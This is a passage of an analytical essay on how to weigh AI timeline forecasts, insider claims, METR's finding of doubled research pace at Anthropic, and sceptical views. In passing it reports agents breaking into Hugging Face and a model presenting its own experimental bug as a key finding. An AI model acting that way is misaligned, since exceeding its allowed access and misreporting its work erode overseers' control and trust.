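Agents would then be reliable at two- to four-hour tasks about a month before OpenAI expects to have an automated researcher, whose projects would last for weeks. Meeting the target would therefore require either faster improvement or a generous definition of an automated researcher. The data are also hard to interpret. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and as they come to trust the agents, they may hand over harder ones, which would hide some of the improvement. For the September figures, another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

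### What company leaders predicted

Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. AI is ahead of nearly everyone's expectations in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents still need help with more than half of research tasks that take an afternoon. AI would have to improve a great deal in the remaining year for the forecast to come true.

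On shorter forecasts, company leaders have done fairly well. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This is a small correction to a six-month forecast, but applying the same factor of one to three to a longer forecast adds years:

```
Amodei, January 2025: the end of 2026 is 23 months away
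    23 to 69 months      December 2026 to October 2030

OpenAI, September 2026: March 2028 is 18 months away
    18 to 54 months      March 2028 to March 2031
```

Todd's rule comes from a short period of unusually fast progress, and nobody knows whether it holds for forecasts several years ahead. More distant goals are more likely to depend on ideas nobody has had yet, so the upper ends of these ranges could be too early.

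### Money, selection and self-report

The obvious reason to distrust company leaders is that they sell AI. Anthropic went public two weeks after METR's report, and investors will pay more for a company whose product is improving at twice the old rate.

Companies can also gain by understating their progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic had planned to have much stronger security and monitoring in place at a factor of two, so it had a reason to stay below that level. METR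 told the public that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The same company may exaggerate to investors and understate to regulators, so an outsider has to ask what it gains from each claim.

A second problem is that people who expect transformative AI soon have more reason to work at an AI company. Suppose 10% of engineers expect it within five years, and that they are five times as likely as other engineers to join. They would then make up about 36% of the company's engineers, even if nobody learned anything from working there. Colleagues also influence one another, so agreement among a thousand employees is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who formed their views independently.

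People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to join AI companies. This explains why insiders expect it sooner than others do, but it doesn't easily explain why they change their minds after joining. A company's staff can't turn over completely in a few months, so if their estimates move sharply in that time, they are probably reacting to something they have seen. An outsider can therefore learn more from changes in insiders' estimates than from the estimates themselves.

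The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure that users of Claude Mythos 5 had given a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that staff had put little effort into their answers and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

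There are good grounds for this caution. In a METR trial described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks, with AI randomly allowed on some and not on others. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

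Other evidence suggests that the gains are real, though it doesn't show their size. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models and found that all of them implied researchers were more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. (Some of Thomas Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.)

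Ajeya Cotra worked in the other direction, starting from METR's doubling and estimating how much faster the researchers' labour would have to be. She had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must advance two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

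She notes that this lines up surprisingly well with the staff's own figure of 12. The agreement is less impressive after allowing for the errors that people make in such polls. With Cotra's assumptions, and with algorithms supplying half of normal progress, the calculation runs the other way like this:

```
overall pace = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(labour speed-up)
```

| Treatment of the poll | Labour speed-up | Overall pace |
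| --- | --- | --- |
| Taken at face value | 12 | 2.2 |
| Corrected for the error in the trial of 16 programmers | 8 | 1.9 |
| Corrected for the gap between an earlier staff figure of 4 and METR's measurement of at most 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The last correction may be too large, since METR thought its own measurement was too low. Allowing for harder ideas would lower all three results. The polls are compatible with both Ord's 1.4 and METR's 2, so an outsider can't use them to choose between the two.

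Insiders' forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. When investors believe that AI will soon do most work, they pay for data centres, which make better AI possible. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and points out that this growth also provides more money for computing power.

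A forecast that attracts money is more likely to come true because of the money, so even someone who only wants to know the date should account for this effect. It matters more when judging a forecaster's insight. If a leader predicts a billion-dollar training run, then raises and spends a billion dollars, the forecast was correct but is weak evidence that the leader understands AI. METR's finding is hard to explain this way, because training compute had not been growing faster than before.

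### How much a confident statement is worth

An outsider can weigh insiders' statements by their likelihood ratios. Suppose the question is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at some company. These probabilities are invented:

| Statement | If the pace has doubled | If it has not | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chief executive tells investors that progress is accelerating | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
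| Staff report large gains in an informal poll | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| The chief scientist asks for rules that would slow the company down | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| An outside auditor with internal data finds a doubling | 70% | 10% | 7 |

If the outsider starts at 20%, the chief executive's statement raises the probability to only 22%, because most chief executives would say the same either way. The auditor's finding raises it to 64%.

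This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that METR's report should not have surprised people. Someone who had learned to ignore announcements from companies seeking investors could reasonably be persuaded by an audit. But he is right about the companies' more specific claims. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. That estimate deserved more weight than a slogan, because a company takes a risk when it publishes a number that others might later check. The outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

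METR's verdict deserves a fairly high ratio partly because its team had not expected to find much acceleration, and auditors are more convincing when their findings surprise them. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Readers also can't tell whether the hidden evidence would have persuaded someone else. Lowering the ratio from 7 to 4 for these reasons would leave the outsider in the example at 50%.

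Statements that seem to go against the speaker's interest are hard to judge. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown the same month. Slowing down alone would hurt either company, but a slowdown that binds every rival would hurt each of them much less, and a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

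Actions can be better evidence than appeals, but they too may involve less sacrifice than they seem to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. But the company's researchers moved most of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total computing power used for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

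### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

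This statement provides almost no evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, since the company explicitly based it on something else. METR's assessment is much better evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had even found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

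The statement is better evidence that a doubling will come soon. Anthropic's staff can see the next models before anyone else, and the admission commits the company to security measures it might have preferred to postpone. A false statement in a share filing can also lead to lawsuits. But the risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to warn investors about anything that might happen, because leaving out a real danger is usually worse for them than mentioning one that never arrives. And Anthropic could hardly have stayed silent once METR had published and Cotra had written that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

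With invented numbers again:

| When Anthropic makes the statement | If a doubling is coming soon | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR has published nothing | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| METR has published its assessment | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

An outsider who put the chance of a doubling at 60% after reading METR's report should raise it to about 69% after reading the filing. Raising it to 88%, as the ratio of 5 would imply, would count much of METR's evidence twice.

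Even if everyone accepted a doubling, the longer forecast would remain uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks that AI will fully automate AI research considerably sooner than he had expected. He has moved less far towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He argues that the speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still appear later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its picture of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic showed it more data.

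## How much confidence near-term milestones can bear

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The age of the field alone suggests a far lower figure. After 70 years without success, Laplace's rule gives 2/73, or 2.7%, for the next two years. Anything higher has to come from other evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the strength that this evidence needs:

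```
prior odds of success within two years    2 : 71, or 1 : 35.5

to reach 10%    odds 1 : 9    likelihood ratio 35.5 / 9 = 4
to reach 50%    odds 1 : 1    likelihood ratio 35.5
to reach 90%    odds 9 : 1    likelihood ratio 35.5 × 9 = 320
```

Davidson's more cautious prior, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, raises the last two ratios to about 185 and 1,660.

The calculation is based on 70 years of failure to build human-level machine intelligence, so it suits AI that can do all white-collar work. The prior should be higher for automated coding, which is an easier goal, and lower for a transformed economy, which would probably take longer.

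### What the evidence can tell apart

The main evidence for an early date is faster research at AI companies, high test scores and solved mathematical problems. All of it would be very surprising if AI that can do all white-collar work were fifty years away. It would be much less surprising if that AI were five years away, and a forecast for the next two years has to compete with that possibility too. Laplace's rule gives 2.7% to the first two years, 9.6% to the eight years after that and 87.7% to everything later. The third column below contains invented figures for how probable the evidence of 2026 would be in each case:

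| Arrival | Prior | Chance of such evidence | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within two years | 2.7% | 60% | 30% |
| In years three to ten | 9.6% | 30% | 53% |
| Later or never | 87.7% | 1% | 16% |

The evidence in this example is 60 times as likely if the milestone is within two years as if it is more than ten years away. It raises the chance of reaching the milestone within two years to only 30%, because most of the probability taken from dates beyond ten years goes to years three to ten. Evidence that ruled out every date beyond ten years, but fitted all earlier dates equally well, would raise the chance to just 22%. To reach 50%, that evidence would also have to be 3.5 times as likely if the milestone is within two years as if it is in years three to ten. To reach 90%, it would have to be about 32 times as likely.

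Faster research doesn't easily supply such a factor. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, and the new pace lasts, the remaining work will take half as long. But the doubling doesn't show how much work remains. Someone who expected another four years at the old pace should now expect two, and someone who expected twenty should expect ten.

Test results have changed some careful observers' forecasts less than one might expect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The change came from AI's success at very large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for the new evidence, beyond any evidence already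 reflected in the 15%. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at such tasks even when they would take a person years, but called the estimates "pretty reflectively unstable".

Solved mathematical problems are better evidence that AI can have new ideas. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts nine solutions in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, four of them by AI alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later. Anyone who thought AI could only recombine what people had already worked out should have changed their mind. These results are weaker evidence about white-collar work in general, where nobody can check a decision the way a computer checks a proof.

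A forecaster might give the three kinds of evidence ratios of 6, 5 and 4. Multiplied together they make 120, which would raise 2.7% to 77%. But the three have a common cause, since companies have put far more computing power into training AI on tasks that a program can grade, and this improves its coding, its proofs and some of its research. A forecaster who already knows that research has sped up should expect high test scores, and might then give them a ratio of only 1.5, and the proofs 1.3:

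```
treated as independent     6 × 5 × 4 = 120          77%
each given the others      6 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 11.7     25%
```

### From automated coding to a changed economy

Someone who reads that AI will automate research in 2027 may take it as a forecast about their own job. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI is technically capable of from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from mixing these up. Forecasts of the next few years usually run through four milestones. The first two columns of figures below are invented, and each gives the chance of reaching a milestone by that date if AI has reached the one before:

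| Milestone | Given the one before, by 2028 | Given the one before, by 2036 | Overall, by 2028 | Overall, by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coding | 70% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Automated AI research | 60% | 90% | 42% | 86% |
| All white-collar work | 40% | 80% | 17% | 68% |
| Transformed economy | 15% | 50% | 2.5% | 34% |

A forecaster could be fairly confident of automated coding by the end of 2028 while nearly ruling out a transformed economy by then. The later steps seem unlikely by that date partly because there is so little time for them. If AI became able to do all white-collar work in the summer of 2028, companies would have about six months to reorganise around it before the year ended.

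The same arithmetic shows how strong the November forecast is. Suppose one of its authors gives a 75% chance that AI will automate AI research in 2027 and a 50% chance that it will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The second milestone includes the first, so the author must think that if AI research is automated in 2027, there is a two-in-three chance that AI will be able to do all other white-collar work by the end of that year, which is on average about six months later. Tadepalli's objection that AI lacks data from other fields applies to this step.

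Multiplying along a chain gives too low an answer if there are ways around a step. AI companies might get to AI that can do all white-collar work by training it directly on office work, while people still lead the research. If that has a 5% chance of succeeding by 2028 in the cases where research isn't automated, the overall figure rises from 17% to 20%:

```
0.42 × 40% + 0.58 × 5% = 20%
```

The economy could also change a great deal without AI doing every office job. For instance, AI would meet Ord's threshold if it doubled the rate of technological progress.

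Several routes justify more confidence than one only if different things could block them. If three routes each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 49%. If the supply of scarce chips decides whether all three work or all three fail, that chance is only 20%.

### Assuming nobody slows it down

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone using their figure to forecast what will happen also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is. That likelihood depends on AI progress, because governments and companies are most likely to intervene if AI is visibly close to the milestone.

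Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers would reach a milestone by 2028 if nobody intervened. In the cases where they would reach it, someone intervenes and prevents it 60% of the time. In the other cases, where progress is slower and less alarming, someone intervenes only 10% of the time.

```
chance at full speed                        50%
chance that it actually arrives             0.5 × 0.4 = 20%
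chance, if nobody turns out to intervene    0.20 / (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%
```

The third figure is lower than the first because the absence of a slowdown is a sign that AI was not getting close. So if no one has intervened by 2028, the milestone should have arrived in only 31% of cases, even though the forecaster's 50% forecast for full-speed progress was correct.

It is also unclear what counts as a slowdown. Benaich reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic paused or rolled back selected research. An American export order in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until 1 July. In the second quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 data-centre projects worth nearly $68 billion. None of this stopped progress, but a forecaster whose prediction doesn't come true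 on time could blame a similar event. That excuse would be more convincing if the forecaster had said beforehand how long a pause, and at how many companies, would invalidate the forecast. Lifland and colleagues especially need such a rule because they are calling for an industry-wide pause.

### The case for longer timelines

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the median date for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. He noted that most people would consider this aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus still thought it might take more than a century. If the yearly chance were constant, a 20-year median would imply a 6.7% chance of full automation in the first two years, more than twice the figure from Laplace's rule.

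Erdil thinks AI could eventually make the world economy double every year or two, but he doubts that AI improving AI will quickly produce superintelligence. His critics reply that he leaves out the effect of AI that thinks much faster and better than any person and could do years of research in months.

Erdil wrote in April 2025, before METR measured a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that doubling lasted and applied to everything remote workers do, the 18 years left until his median date would shrink to about nine, moving the date to around 2036. Erdil could reasonably deny the second condition, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. But his dates were already moving earlier. Ord notes in his Forethought essay that they did so between 2023 and March 2026, while Kokotajlo's moved later.

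The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and people adopting those products. In Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, the method is a language model, the product is a code editor, and the early adopters are people who use the editor to make simple apps. Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

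In *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, Weinberg traces Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with *AI 2027* to two of its assumptions. The first is that AI coders can greatly speed up AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think automation will more probably increase gradually, as it has for years, than arrive at a single moment. The second is that advanced AI can quickly take control of enough of the physical world to change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations adapt slowly, that medicine and law are decades behind what AI methods allow, and that regulators limit the speed of adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous.

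In *AI 2027*, AI companies avoid these limits by building robots in special economic zones, free of the usual rules. Converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and production in the scenario reaches a million a month by mid-2028. Even at that rate, building one robot for each of America's about 170 million workers would take 14 years. Robots could shorten this by working longer hours and building more factories, but the last milestone could still come years after the third.

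AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year. This is some evidence against the first part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because it is fast for a gradual increase, although people still set the tasks and AI didn't take over at any single moment. The part about adoption has held up better, since AI has had no large effect on output or employment so far.

In September 2025 AI as Normal Technology, the pair's newsletter, said that one product update is very little evidence about the course of AI, and that readers who had moved towards the thesis after a disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis. This is good advice, and it applies equally to one impressive release, but not to a year of releases, audits and proofs that mostly point the same way.

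Alexander accepts much of what they say about adoption but still expects AGI soon. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs less than three years after AGI arrives. Personal computers took about 20 years to be used in most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far and, unlike computers, could eventually plan its own adoption. He considers regulation the best argument for a long delay, though it delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. He also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and half of knowledge work automated by 2030 is about 6%.

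He also expects AI to take a median of four years to go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts in most fields. His median for adoption is ten years. On this view, slow adoption would not keep AI from becoming superhuman, and a forecaster who looked only at employment might see a normal economy until AI had reached that level.

### Testing AI on real jobs

Standard tests leave out much of white-collar work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which used tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models met the organisation's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of test scores. This 17-point gap is a good reason not to infer a date for white-collar automation from a test score.

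Epoch AI's staff grade the output by hand against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague, as Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), their account of an earlier round. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task, and 65% means that a person would have to find and fix the mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a limit on the length of answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. The model reported this as a key finding about the AI systems it was testing.

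An AI can meet a high average share of a task's requirements and still be far from automating the task. If a task has 20 requirements and an AI independently meets each one 95% of the time, it will meet all of them in only 36% of attempts. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would have to meet each requirement 99.5% of the time. Automation can also arrive suddenly, because a small improvement in an already high success rate on each requirement turns many failed tasks into acceptable ones.

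The headline result also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If its staff keep removing tasks that AI can do, AI will keep failing every task in the test, however much of the work it has taken over. The number of tasks removed would then be more informative than the test result.

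The Remote Labor Index keeps its tasks, 240 real freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, and people judge whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate:

```
odds at 2.5%     0.026
odds at 16.1%    0.19, so 7.5 times higher in eight months
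odds at 90%      9, so another 47 times higher
time needed      8 × log(47) / log(7.5) = 15 months
```

That would be in autumn 2027. Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, and the projects include only work that a client can hand to a stranger. Still, AI fails at five out of six projects and is improving fast enough that this could change within two years, so the index gives some support to both sides.

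Epoch AI's result is therefore mild evidence against a very early date. Suppose the best models would have a 70% chance of still failing every task if AI able to do all white-collar work were less than two years away, and a 95% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.74, which would lower a 30% forecast of such AI within two years to 24%. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

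### If today's methods are not enough

Some researchers think that large language models can never become AGI, however much computing power companies use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 and thought many would agree that returns to scaling were diminishing. The faster progress since then counts against his claim about scaling, but it counts less against his AGI forecast, because AI can improve quickly at many things and still lack something essential.

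Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if the objection is right, AGI needn't be far away. Nine years have passed since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and sixteen since modern deep learning began. He applies Lindy's law to the wait for another advance of the same size:

```
chance within x years = x / (x + years since the last one)

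as big as the transformer     2 years: 2/11 = 18%     3 years: 3/12 = 25%
as big as deep learning       2 years: 2/18 = 11%     5 years: 5/21 = 24%
```

He concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should still give it a 25% chance of coming within three to five years. Companies took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but they spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the data centres to scale up the next advance.

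This is a good answer to anyone who rules out AGI in the next decade because it needs a new paradigm. It is a weaker basis for a forecast of the next two years, because the next big advance might not be the one that AGI needs. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the 18% falls to 9%, before allowing any time to develop the idea. Alexander's own list of landmarks also shows how unreliable Lindy's law can be. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. A forecaster using the law in 2009 would have expected to wait another 42 years, but deep learning arrived the next year.

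Alexander also argues that companies haven't found a new paradigm because they haven't needed one, and that if scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already have and progress would continue. Companies have far more researchers and money for such a search than the field had after 1967. But the argument depends on one of those ideas working, and Marcus and LeCun's colleagues have yet to show that their own proposals work.

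### What makes a forecast checkable

One of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is, in full, "AGI 2027." The forecast has no definition, probability or rule for deciding whether it came true. Marcus predicted the opposite, and both could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

Some people already think AGI exists. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said so at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* that argued earlier models were already AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Because he states his definition, readers can assess his judgement against it.

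The same list contains much better forecasts. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Anyone will be able to look up such a rule. Another is that an autonomous AI team, choosing its own research agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models when both have the same time and computing power. That would be strong evidence of automated AI research, and the AI team could not have won by using more resources.

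Vague wording makes forecasts harder to grade. The State of AI Report graded a 2018 forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion as partly right, while admitting that it was unclear how to evaluate it. The report gave partial credit to five of the ten forecasts from 2025, compared with eight of the 59 before that. One of the five, on whether opposition to data centres would sway the November elections, was graded in October. "AGI 2027" could also be graded too early if the next report comes out before 2027 is over.

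A stated definition doesn't always make a forecast easy to check:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Stated probability | Who could check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of AI Report, AGI | Not stated | None | Nobody |
| State of AI Report, AI research team | AI beats human-led research with equal resources | None | Anyone, if a company publishes the comparison |
| Lifland and colleagues, automated AI research | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human team without AI | "Likely" in 2027 | Mostly insiders |
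| Redwood Research, automated AI research | AI fully automates research and development by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% | Mostly insiders |
| LEAP panel, AGI | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100 | Anyone, by counting votes |

The definition used by Lifland and colleagues is clear, but it describes a choice that no company will face, since none has to give up either its AI or its staff. Outsiders would have to infer a company's preference from how it hires and how fast its models improve.

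Probabilities make a forecast more useful but harder to refute, because a single outcome can't show that 50% was wrong. Repeated forecasts help because readers can see how each person responds to news. FutureSearch tracks researchers, including Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions of AGI and ranges of uncertainty. It notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them.

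Forecasters can also name in advance the results that would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. People who expect transformative AI soon need a similar test for when to lengthen their timelines. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. If they were still below 60% a year later on tasks of the same difficulty, a forecaster who had expected automated AI research by the end of 2027 would have very little basis left for that forecast.
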